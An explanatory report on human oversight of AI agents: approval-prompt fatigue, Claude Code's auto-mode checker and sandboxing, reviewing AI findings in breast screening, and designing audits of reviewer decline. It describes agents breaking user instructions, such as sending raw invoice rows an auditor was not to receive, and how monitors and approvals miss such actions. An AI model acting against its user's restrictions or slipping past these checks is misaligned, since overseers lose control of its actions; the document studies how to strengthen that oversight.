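Users approve 97% of single prompts, but Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work. Some of these rejections have little to do with vigilance, because a plan is a draft and people expect to revise drafts. The high rejection rate still suggests that people read the plans. A plan also arrives once, in prose, when the user is thinking about what they want.

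Experienced users also supervise agents differently. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of Claude Code use, newer users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. More experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

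This reading is plausible, but interruptions don't measure how often users catch dangerous actions. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Stopping a harmful action isn't among the five most common reasons. A rise in interruptions is also partly automatic, because users who stop approving every step can no longer object at the prompt and have more need to interrupt. The most experienced group had completed 750 sessions in about five months, so they were unusually heavy users who may have worked this way from early on.

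The 17 experienced developers interviewed in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) described a good deal of oversight that happens outside permission prompts. They set limits before the agent began, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. They also took shortcuts, such as treating code that passed its tests as correct. Mitchell and colleagues cite the same interviews for another shortcut, assuming that the agent will follow its plan. So although approving a plan is a good way to settle what the user wants, something still has to check that the agent keeps to it.

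Careful review of an agent's finished code can't make up for careless approval of its actions, because reading a password file or deleting a database may leave no trace in the code. Developers who review code carefully also don't necessarily read approval prompts carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

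Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. This may be because they use agents more, although the association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used them. Developers who inspected the line-by-line changes to the code tended to review several risky kinds of action more closely before approving them. These findings rely on self-reports, and people can't report what they let through without noticing.

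### What a prompt should show

Suppose a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and later asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is ordinary, so an attentive reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it.

The example comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), which tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, six of them about actions that broke the user's instructions. The last two columns of the table come from the pooled approval rates.

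| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 1.77 | 0.19 |

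More detailed prompts made people better at telling unsafe actions from harmless ones, and also more inclined to refuse. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. It is less clear whether organising those facts around the consequence helps further. The adjusted difference between the last two rows was an improvement of 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening. The consequence statement did save about five seconds per decision.

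In the invoice case, the reviewer read in the statement that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that sending it would pass them to the auditor. The statement didn't label this a violation. The user's original restriction appeared word for word at the top of the screen, and the reviewer could open the records behind the statement. Those records came from a separate monitor, not from the agent's own account of its work.

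When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions whether they saw the log or the consequence statement. The statements in the user study were also correct by design. In a separate test, the monitor detected 89.2% of violations, and a reviewer who relies on its statements will probably miss the rest. Half the actions in the study were unsafe, presumably a larger share than in ordinary work, where all four approval rates for unsafe actions are likely to be higher.

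A clearer display can also make people overconfident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed errors when they reviewed lists of an agent's steps. A redesigned display raised their confidence, especially when they were wrong.

Most prompts in current products are at the poor end of this range. The survey *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that the typical prompt is a single-line raw command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of 290 reports of agents mishandling files.

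### What to send to a person, and how often

Sending people fewer prompts doesn't guarantee that they will scrutinise the rest. Yan gave a second group an automated check that let 8 of the 18 actions run and left the other 10, including all 7 excesses, for people to review. This group approved 46.1% of the excesses, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw all 18 actions. The check brought no visible benefit, but 18 prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so there was little fatigue to relieve.

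A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved 66.8% of the excesses that came back to them. That figure looks worse because the people who chose "never" had already blocked some of the actions they would have refused, but the group still let 60% of the excesses through when those blocked actions are counted. Yan couldn't establish why, and the simulated day had no real consequences. Even so, setting a risky action to "ask" is a much weaker safeguard than it sounds.

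People also switch prompts off, so requiring approval for every action may lead to no review at all. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with all permission checks bypassed, according to Anthropic's figures from before the default changed. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 file-handling reports.

The first step is to remove approval requests that a person needn't answer. A sandbox limits an agent's commands to certain files and networks. Sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%, according to Anthropic figures quoted in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, but it works only if someone has set the boundary correctly. An agent can also change files under version control, which keeps earlier copies, without advance approval, because the user can inspect and reverse the changes afterwards. For other reversible actions,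 Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel.

Some actions should never depend on an approval prompt. Claude Code's checker is now meant to always block sending code or secrets to an outside party, and a user who wants to do it anyway has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. A moment's inattention usually lets a risky action through when there is a prompt, but leaves it undone when the user has to start it.

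| Kind of action | What decides | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary edits to files with saved earlier versions | Nothing in advance | Reviews the finished changes |
| Commands that can't affect anything outside a sandbox | The sandbox | Sets the boundary at the start |
| Actions the organisation never wants, such as sending out passwords | A fixed block | Runs the command personally if there is a good reason |
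| Other commands with outside effects | An automated checker that has the authorised scope | States the scope and can read the log |
| Irreversible changes, production systems, or unclear instructions | A person | Sees the instruction, the exact action and its consequence |

The last row is close to what developers ask for. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted an agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check in when instructions were ambiguous. Ambiguity is a good reason to check in because only the user can resolve it. A good question then offers a choice, such as whether to delete only the local branches or the shared ones too, so that the user can't answer "approve" by reflex.

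Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes production changes themselves. Given how its own testers performed, that advice makes sense only if the review is slower and better informed than theirs, and is done by someone who knows the system and would suffer from its loss. The most destructive actions should also go through an automated check that a person's approval can't accidentally override.

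Irreversible actions should be rare. When Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million actions by agents built on the company's models, Claude rated only 0.8% as irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions would produce four approval prompts if only irreversible actions needed approval. The figure covers many kinds of agent, and a team that works directly on live systems should expect more prompts.

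Filtering greatly reduces the attention reviewers need to give. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and people take 16 seconds over a bare prompt, as Hossain's volunteers did, and catch 13.6% of dangerous actions. Each catch then takes about 33 hours of reviewing. If filtering raises the share of dangerous actions to one in ten, each catch takes about 41 minutes, even if people take 33 seconds over each prompt and still catch only 13.6% of the dangerous actions they see. At the hit rate that Hossain and colleagues found with their best prompt, it would take about seven minutes. These inputs come from different studies, and the calculation leaves out dangerous actions that the filter lets through without review.

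No experiment has established how many prompts a person can answer well. In Anthropic's test, detection dropped after 50 prompts, but most testers were missing the dangerous command long before that, so a limit just under 50 would not be safe. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and training them to notice their own fatigue, but rotation would bring only a modest gain if a fresh reviewer catches just 17% of dangerous commands.

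Teams can base the number of approvals on how much time people will spend on them. Twenty considered decisions at 33 seconds each take 11 minutes, which is perhaps as much as a developer will tolerate in a session spent on something else, though this is a guess rather than a measured limit. If an agent regularly needs more than twenty approvals per session, the team should identify recurring questions and settle them with a clearer scope, a better sandbox or a fixed block.

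Claude Code has already moved most of these decisions from the user to an automated checker. Auto mode is now the default for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The agent returns to manual approval if it can't make progress after the checker blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session. The prompts that follow deserve more suspicion than usual, and the screen should show which actions the checker blocked and why. If it shows only the next command, the user may approve an action the checker has just blocked.

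## Judging a model's finding that reviewers cannot see

Clearer prompts and more rest can help reviewers notice problems they would recognise if they looked properly, but not patterns that a model has found and people can't see. A reviewer who checks such a pattern will report that nothing is there, just as a tired reviewer does after overlooking something obvious. The two rejections look the same in the record, and so does the rejection of a finding that was wrong, which is often the most likely explanation.

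Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, reported that models could identify patients' race from X-rays, which experts could not do. The researchers could confirm this without seeing the pattern themselves, by comparing the predictions with patients' recorded race. If they had asked radiologists to confirm each prediction by eye, they would have concluded that the models were guessing.

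Reviewers may sometimes miss a pattern only because nobody has taught them to see it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, an AI system that mastered chess by playing against itself. They used example positions to teach the concepts to four top grandmasters, who got better at solving such positions. Four players are too few to say how much of the gain came from the concepts and how much from practice.

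### Cancers that AI flagged and readers dismissed

Breast screening provides the best current evidence on these disagreements, because later diagnoses show who was right. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) took past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres and replaced the second reader's decision with that of a Google AI system. Pairs of readers then settled the disputed cases, a step called arbitration, and could see the boxes the AI had drawn around suspicious areas. One centre also sent cases to arbitration when both first opinions favoured recall.

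The researchers followed the women's records for 39 months and found interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear result but before the next screening, and next-round cancers, which doctors find at the next screening three years later.

| Share of later cancers flagged | Interval cancers | Next-round cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Two human readers, before arbitration | 15.4% | 12.8% |
| One human reader and AI, before arbitration | 32.4% | 34.0% |
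| Two human readers, after arbitration | 5.9% | 5.5% |
| One human reader and AI, after arbitration | 8.8% | 8.1% |

Arbitration removed most of the AI's advantage. The readers overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer, including 28 with interval cancers and 52 with next-round cancers. But they also correctly overruled it on 2,307 of the 3,124 women without cancer whom it had flagged, so about 96% of their 2,400 rejections were right. Recalling all 2,400 women would have meant about 25 needless recalls for each woman with cancer, even if the follow-up tests had found every tumour.

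The count of 93 cases also overstates how often the AI had found the cancer. Experts had recorded the cancer's location for 84 of the women. The AI marked the right place in 44 of these cases and one of two or more cancers in another four, but its boxes were in the wrong place in the other 36. A reader who rejected a box around healthy tissue was right about the box, even though the woman had cancer elsewhere.

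Some apparent successes are coincidences. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a companion study of 115,973 women, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found that the same system, working alone, flagged 25% of later interval cancers. But it flagged 6.5% of all women, so random flags at that rate would have caught about 6.5% of these cancers, which suggests that roughly a quarter of its successes were luck. The marked locations suggest a similar figure. A random mark should fall on the wrong breast about half the time, and 12% of the successful flags were on the wrong breast, which implies about 24% were coincidental.

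Readers also have information that the AI lacks. The system in the London study didn't use earlier mammograms, which were available for 75% of the 93 women, compared with about half of all women in the AI group's arbitrations. A spot that hasn't changed for years is usually harmless, though sometimes it is a slow-growing cancer. So some of the dismissals were probably judgements about a mark the readers could see, and more rest might not have changed them.

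A Norwegian review shows how much earlier images can influence such judgements. Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence*, examined 120 mammograms that two AI models had scored as high-risk, although the women had no cancer in the next two screening rounds. The models had mostly marked calcifications (small calcium deposits). Two radiologists rated 93% of the mammograms as clearly negative when they had earlier images to compare, but only 58% of a similar set when they didn't. The radiologists knew that none of the women had cancer, so the percentages are a poor guide to ordinary reading, but the difference between them is still informative.

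People overrule one another's correct suspicions too. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, a 2022 study of readers working without AI, found that women had higher odds of later cancer if a consensus meeting had discussed and dismissed their mammograms than if both readers had cleared them.

### Whether anyone could have seen them

Radiologists can check whether a missed cancer was visible by re-examining the old image after the diagnosis. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists did this for 46 interval cancers. They knew where each cancer had appeared but not what the AI had marked. They classed eight as obvious misses, ten as having subtle but significant signs and nine as having only non-specific signs. In the remaining 19,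 they saw nothing at the site that warranted a recall.

The AI marked the right place in 10 of the 18 cancers with obvious or significant signs, but in only one of the 19 where the radiologists saw nothing to act on. Doctors had diagnosed 17 of those 19 more than a year after the screening, so many of the tumours may have been too small to show at all in the original image.

An earlier Norwegian study found more candidates for patterns that people can't see. *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* examined 120 interval cancers to which an AI system had given its highest risk score. In 37 of them, the AI had marked the right spot even though radiologists who knew the location classed the image as negative. Because the study selected high-scoring cancers, it can't show how common such cases are. Some of the marks may also have been right by chance. The AI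 had marked the spot in both X-ray views for only 21% of correctly marked cancers with non-specific signs or none, compared with 48% of those with clearer signs.

In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), three radiologists reviewed mammograms from 242 interval cancers mixed with 90 normal mammograms, without being told where the cancers were. The AI could read only 119 of the cancers because the other images came from incompatible machines. The radiologists had classed 82 of those 119 as showing no abnormality. The AI scored 13.4% of those 82 at 50 or more out of 100, the same proportion as in a cancer-free reference group. At this cut-off, it therefore did no better than chance on these cancers, although the researchers present the result as evidence that AI can identify risk where radiologists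 see nothing. Among the 37 cancers that the radiologists found suspicious, 51% reached the same score.

A second look can catch many visible cancers that the first missed. In Germany, an AI "safety net" prompted radiologists to reconsider some mammograms they had judged normal. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists saw this alert in 2,233 examinations and accepted it in 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. In the images where they accepted the alert, radiologists could see enough to act once they looked again. Only later diagnoses can show how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were also correct.

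On this evidence, most of the cancers that AI correctly locates and people miss have some visible sign. A smaller group may be imperceptible to people. The 37 Norwegian cases are the best candidates, but nobody has a reliable estimate of the group's size.

### When people supply the answer key

Checks that rely on human confirmation can't measure correct findings that reviewers cannot see. If a model flags 100 cases, 20 of which are real, and reviewers confirm 12 of those 20 and reject everything else, they would report a precision (the share of flags that are correct) of 12%, when the true figure is 20%. Adding reviewers doesn't help if none of them can see the pattern, even if they all agree with each other.

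The figure can also be right by accident. If the reviewers also confirmed 8 of the 80 false flags, measured precision would be exactly 20%, but 8 of the 20 confirmed cases would be wrong. The correction used for feature scores can solve this only if the team knows the reviewers' hit rate on patterns they can't see. Planted items that people have verified by eye can't be used to measure that rate because they contain no such patterns.

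Human confirmation also favours models that find what people already know how to find. Suppose a second model is right about 20 of its 100 flags, all 20 are visible to reviewers, and reviewers confirm 18. It would appear 50% more precise than the first model, although both are equally precise. The first may be more useful because it finds cases that people would otherwise miss.

Medical studies sometimes build this bias into their results. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI system on 15,356 German women. The AI flagged 1,223, a consensus meeting recalled 424 of them, and 102 had breast cancer. The study counted the other 799 flagged women as negative because the meeting recommended no further tests. Lehnen and colleagues acknowledge that their follow-up was too short to find later cancers and that they may have underestimated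 the AI's value.

The London results give a rough idea of how much this matters. Of the 2,400 flags that readers rejected there, 80 (3.3%) were for women with interval or next-round cancers. At that rate, about 27 of the 799 German women would have a later cancer, and the AI's precision would rise from 8.3% to 10.5%. The true figure is probably lower, because German women return for screening after two years instead of three and some of the matches would be coincidental.

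Even when researchers follow patients, their choice of cases can exclude real findings that reviewers cannot see. In Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, two experts reviewed every area that an AI system had marked. They saw only normal tissue in 23 of these areas, and all 23 were false alarms. But the study included only women whose cancer was detected at screening and women with two years of normal follow-up. It would therefore have excluded a woman whose cancer was invisible at screening and appeared a year later.

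Expert answer keys can also be wrong in fields with exact answers. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems that experts had already solved. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 49 correctly when it could search the web, but the researchers had initially marked several of those 49 answers wrong. They consulted the experts, who found subtle errors in their own solutions and, after correcting them, agreed with the model's answer in every case.

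Rechecking only the answers that disagree with the key can raise a model's score but never lower it, because nobody looks for errors that the model and the expert share. This is a minor concern in *TheoPhysEval* because its answers are hard to guess, though some of the experts had used AI tools.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physicists checked the question and the reference solution before judging the model, and classified each disputed case as an error in the benchmark, the grader or the model. Teams that review AI findings could likewise check the reviewer's work before counting a rejection as the model's error.

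### Retesting with rested readers

The physicists could recognise their mistakes once they looked again. A retest can show how many of the eight missed cases in the example are also mistakes that the reviewers would recognise on a second look. Suppose the reviewers originally saw each flagged case without being told where the model had found something.

First, the team mixes the eight cases with 32 false flags that the reviewers had rejected. This keeps the share of real cases at a fifth, as in the original 100, so that a higher share doesn't lead readers to lower their thresholds. Rested readers examine all 40 without knowing which are real. Next, the team marks the location of the model's finding in every case, including the false ones, and the readers look again at the cases they rejected. The results might look like this (the figures are invented).

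| Stage | Real cases recognised | False flags accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rested readers, no location | 3 of 8 | 2 of 32 |
| Same readers, location marked | 2 of the remaining 5 | 3 of the remaining 30 |
| Still rejected | 3 | 27 |

The first three cases were probably oversights. The next two seem to be visible but hard to find, so showing reviewers the location would help more than giving them a break. These reviewers cannot perceive the last three, at least without training. Rested reviewers would have confirmed 15 of the 20 real cases, and 17 if the locations were also marked, so even good working conditions would leave some correct findings unconfirmed.

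The false flags are essential because a mark can persuade people to see something that isn't there. Once the readers saw the marks, they accepted 10% of the remaining false flags. At that rate, suggestion alone would lead them to accept an average of 0.5 of the five real cases. They accepted two, but the numbers are far too small to be sure the difference isn't chance, so a team would have to pool many such cases.

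Readers can also see a finding on a second look for reasons other than rest. To test whether rest matters, the team can show readers half the cases at the start of a session and the other half near the end. If readers see the missed findings equally often in both halves, the benefit came from looking twice. That result would not be surprising in mammography, where detection changes little over a reading session.

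Hindsight can also bias this judgement, because a faint shadow looks more suspicious to someone who knows that a tumour grew there. The radiologists in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* therefore reviewed the screening image before the image taken at diagnosis. They also used a middle category, "minimal signs", for cancers that were visible in retrospect but too subtle to count as missed. Without this category, a team would have to either blame reviewers for reasonable decisions or call a faint sign invisible.

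Published reviews usually include only one stage of this retest. The radiologists in Subelack and colleagues' study didn't know the location, while those in Moshina and colleagues' study did. Running both stages with the same readers and cases would show how many cancers readers can see only when someone points to them.

The "still rejected" group can shrink if people learn. A team could train readers on some confirmed examples and test them on new ones, much as the grandmasters studied AlphaZero's concepts. If the readers improve on the new examples, they had been limited by not knowing what to look for rather than by what their eyes could detect.

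### When people believe a wrong finding

Telling reviewers to trust the model more would recover some of these cases, but it would also increase automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

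The radiologists studied by Sossavi and colleagues were more sceptical. Four of them reviewed mammograms that either an AI or another radiologist had read first. After allowing for whether the first reading was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reading came from the AI. The radiologists also corrected 19.1% of errors when they knew whether the first reader was a person or an AI, compared with 13.6% when they didn't. However, they dismissed 13 correct AI flags.

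The readers' preparation may explain why the two experiments differ. Dratsch and colleagues' readers first saw ten correct AI suggestions, whereas Sossavi and colleagues' had read a summary of the AI's accuracy and common mistakes. Even these better-informed readers corrected only 9 of 42 AI false alarms about benign masses, compared with 29 of 46 about large, benign calcifications. Knowing that an AI makes mistakes apparently helps less when the mistake looks like a real cancer.

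A pattern can also predict well for the wrong reason. In Kelly and colleagues' study, the AI flagged 10.9% of women whose mammograms came from a newer machine, but 6.3% of those imaged on an older model from the same manufacturer. The two groups of women may have differed, but the researchers attribute the gap to a shift in the data. If a hospital sent women with suspicious symptoms to one machine, a model could predict cancer partly by recognising that machine's images, and then fail elsewhere. A model that can recognise race might use differences in how often doctors diagnose a disease in each group, without detecting the disease.

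### What can replace the eye

If reviewers can't see a pattern that a model has found, the team needs another way to test it. The right test depends on whether the team doubts that the pattern is real, that it holds elsewhere, or that the model relies on it.

| Test | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Later outcomes | Whether the predicted event happened | The event may have begun after the prediction, or the match may be luck |
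| Prediction on new data | Whether the pattern holds in other places and periods | The new data may contain the same artefact |
| Intervention on the model | Whether the model's output depends on the pattern | The model may depend on an artefact |
| Formal checking | Whether a conclusion follows from exact premises | The formal statement may not mean what people intended |

Later outcomes are the most direct test, but only if the team keeps the findings that reviewers rejected. The team should decide in advance how long to wait and what counts as a match. In mammography, a match should require the cancer to appear where the model marked it. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* describes ten interval cancers in images that an AI had scored as intermediate or elevated risk. The AI had marked the cancer in three and a different region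 in seven. Counting all ten as successes would more than triple the apparent number of cancers found. The team should also check how often the event follows when the model hasn't flagged anything, to estimate how many matches are coincidental.

New data can reveal problems that reviewers would struggle to see in single cases. Kelly and colleagues ran their AI at 12 screening sites without letting it affect patients' care. At first, using a threshold set on older images, it flagged 11.3% of women in one service and 12.3% in the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The threshold had to change, but the AI still ranked women with cancer above those without as well as before, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.98. A team that looked only at the extra false alarms might have rejected a useful model.

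In an intervention, researchers change the suspected pattern and measure how the model's output changes. With an image, they could replace the marked area with healthy-looking tissue and see whether the risk score falls more than when they replace a random area of the same size. With a language model, they can suppress a feature that nobody can interpret and check whether the predicted behaviour disappears. This shows what the model uses, even if no person can describe it. It doesn't show that the model is right, since removing a scanner's artefact could lower the score just as much as removing a tumour.

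Formal checking works when people can state the claim exactly, as they can in mathematics but not when judging whether a shadow is a tumour or a tweet is ironic. Chandra and colleagues note that OpenAI published a formal proof with its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A program can check every step of such a proof, so the proof's validity doesn't depend on whether a reviewer finds it convincing. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the original question.

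Until one of these tests is possible, a team should record a finding that nobody can see as "unconfirmed" instead of "false". In the example, it would report that reviewers had confirmed 12 of the 100 flags and that 88 still awaited an outcome. How to act on the 88 depends on the harm a mistake would cause. Warren and colleagues mention earlier follow-up and additional imaging as possible uses of AI in screening. Either would be easier to justify than surgery when nobody can see the pattern the model found.

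## Testing your own reviewers for decline

A fatigue test needs targets that reviewers can recognise when they are fresh. The main difficulty is getting enough of them, but a team that does can measure its own reviewers instead of guessing from data on mammogram readers or paid testers.

### The audit in order

1. Define a session and a break. A break is any gap longer than a set number of minutes, and a session is everything between two breaks.
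2. Put the items in random order.
3. Add items with known answers at random positions, both targets and harmless items, while keeping targets about as rare as in live work.
4. Have a second reviewer work through the same items in reverse order.
5. Log when each reviewer opens and finishes each item, and the order they really followed.
6. Write down the whole analysis before the first session starts.

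Researchers have used different gap lengths to define a break. Backmann and colleagues used 15 minutes in Norway, while Taylor-Phillips and colleagues used an hour in their 2012 study of one English centre. In the 2024 English analysis, researchers used 20 minutes because readers very rarely spent longer than that on one decision, then repeated the analysis with limits from 10 minutes to eight hours. But a reviewer may spend an hour on one of an agent's code changes, so the log needs to record when they open each item as well as when they decide on it. Even then, the reviewer may have spent a gap in a meeting rather than resting.

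Very short sessions should be analyzed separately. In sessions with a single case, Norwegian radiologists correctly flagged a cancer in 47.7 of every 1,000 cases, compared with 3.6 per 1,000 in sessions of more than 120 cases. Presumably a colleague had often pointed out the suspicious case. If a team includes these sessions, its reviewers will appear to perform very well at first and then decline sharply.

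Choices like these are the reason for the last step. A team that tries five independent analyses, each at the 5% significance level, has a 23% chance of at least one "significant" result when performance hasn't changed. Analyses that apply different break rules to the same data overlap, so the real risk is lower, but still well above 5%. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues finalised the CO-OPS trial's analysis plan before collecting any data, though they added the comparison of early and late positions afterwards. A team's plan should state the break rule, the exclusions, the regression and the smallest decline that would change how people work.

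### Why the second reviewer works backwards

If all reviewers see the items in the same order, you can't tell whether their performance dropped because they were tired or because they reached a run of harder items. In one of the radiology experiments that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues re-examined in 2014, radiologists read 30 easier bone X-rays and then 30 harder ones, so the researchers had to add a term for difficulty to their model.

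Reversing the order separates the two effects. Suppose that fresh reviewers find 85% of the targets in one half of a batch and 75% in the other, harder half. Tiredness takes 6 points off whichever half comes last. (These figures are invented.)

| | Worked first | Worked last | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward order | 85% (easier half) | 69% (harder half) | −16 |
| Reverse order | 75% (harder half) | 79% (easier half) | +4 |
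| Average of the two | 80% | 74% | −6 |

The average change is the effect of time on task, because the difference in difficulty cancels out. Half the gap between the two changes, (−16 − 4)/2 = −10, is the difference in difficulty. Reversing the order guarantees that difficulty is balanced within each pair. Random order would also balance it over many batches, but an audit may have only a few dozen targets per reviewer, and the hard ones can easily end up together by chance.

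The calculation assumes that tiredness reduces performance by the same number of points on easy and hard items. It also works best if each reviewer does some batches in each direction. Otherwise, if the forward reviewer tires faster than the backward one, the difference between them will look like a difference between items.

The CO-OPS trial is a good model here. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2014), in *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, planned to assign each batch at random to one of four arrangements:

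| | First reader | Second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Same order | Forward | Forward |
| Same order | Backward | Backward |
| Opposite order | Forward | Backward |
| Opposite order | Backward | Forward |

Although the trial was about opposite orders, it had both readers go backward in some batches so that reading backward would not reveal which group a batch belonged to. Comparing the two same-order arrangements also shows whether reading backward does any harm in itself. Some readers did find it awkward because they had to reverse the paperwork too.

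The protocol expected readers to depart from the assigned order in about 1 case in 500. In the opposite-order group, they did so for 51,599 of 603,528 women, or about 1 in 12. Reviewers who put off difficult items move them to the end, so analyzing by actual position would make reviewers look worse late in the session than they are. A team should therefore record the actual order but use the assigned position in its main analysis.

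A team can replay recorded agent tasks in reverse order, keeping the steps within each task in their original sequence. Reviewers can't approve a live agent's actions in reverse, because each step depends on the one before.

### The regression

Comparing the first and second halves of a session is a reasonable start, but a regression uses the exact position of every target and can allow for differences between reviewers and items. For a given reviewer and target, let p be the chance of a hit and x the number of items since the last break, in hundreds. Then

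log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x + u + vx + w

The log-odds of a hit start at an average level, β₀, and change by an average of β₁ with every hundred items. The term u is how far this reviewer starts above or below average, v is how far this reviewer's change differs from the average change, and w is how easy this target is. If the hit rate falls from 80% to 70% over 100 items, the odds fall from 4 to 2.33, and β₁ is about −0.54.

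The v term is easy to leave out. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, show why it matters with the example of a pet-food company that compares two recipes by recording 56 meals from only seven cats. Some cats eat more than others, and some prefer one recipe, so a few cats with strong preferences can decide the result. In simulations, models that allowed for differences in appetite but not in preference could have "catastrophically high" false-positive rates.

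If ten reviewers check 1,000 items each, you still have a sample of only ten reviewers. If two of them tire badly, a model that doesn't let the rate of decline vary between reviewers may make it look almost certain that reviewers in general get worse.

The w term requires more than one person to see the same target, which reversed pairs provide. A team may also need to let the slope change during a session. In the 2024 English analysis, recalls fell fastest at the start, so the researchers allowed a change in slope at the 20th and 40th cases.

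To estimate changes in the threshold and in discrimination separately, a team can include the harmless items and replace the log-odds with the function z from the formulas for d′ and c:

z(chance of a flag) = −(c₀ + c₁x) + (d₀ + d₁x)T

Here T is ½ for a target and −½ for a harmless item, and the reviewer and item terms are the same as before. A positive c₁ means the threshold rises during the session, and a negative d₁ means discrimination falls.

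### When reviewers choose how long to work

Suppose half of a team's reviewers stop after 50 items and the other half go on to 100. (The hit rates are again invented.)

| | Items 1–50 | Items 51–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who stop at 50 | 60% | – |
| Reviewers who continue | 90% | 80% |
| Everyone together | 75% | 80% |

The pooled hit rate rises by 5 points, even though everyone who continued got worse by 10, because the weaker reviewers are missing from the second column. If the weaker reviewers had worked the longer sessions, pooling would have exaggerated the decline.

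*Computational Social Scientist Beware* (Lerman, 2017) describes this happening in real data from the question-and-answer website Stack Exchange. When all sessions were pooled, answers written later in a session were more likely to be accepted as the best, but among sessions of the same length, each successive answer was less likely to be accepted. The pooled trend rose because people who had long sessions gave better answers throughout and supplied most of the late ones.

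The reviewer terms in the regression correct for differences between people, but not for the same person working longer on good days. *Evidence of Online Performance Deterioration in User Sessions on Reddit*, for example, found that longer sessions started with longer, higher-scoring comments. The team should therefore compare sessions of equal length or add a term for each session.

Lerman also suggests a check that takes a few lines of code: shuffling the order of each reviewer's results within each session, which removes any real effect of position, and plotting the pooled trend again. In the example, the reviewers who continued would average 85% in both columns after shuffling, and the pooled rate would rise from 72.5% to 85%. A trend that remains after shuffling comes from the mix of sessions, not from changes within them.

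Some reviewers stop because they feel their attention going, and neither equal lengths nor shuffling deals with this. The team has to set the length of each session, ideally at random beforehand, and record anyone who stops early. This measures what happens when people have to continue, which an employer considering a quota needs to know.

Random assignment can also test a remedy. If half of the sessions include a 15-minute break after item 50, the difference in hit rates on items 51 to 100 is the effect of the break.

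### How many targets the audit needs

To compare two hit rates, p₁ and p₂, with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference) at the 5% significance level, each half of the session needs n targets:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

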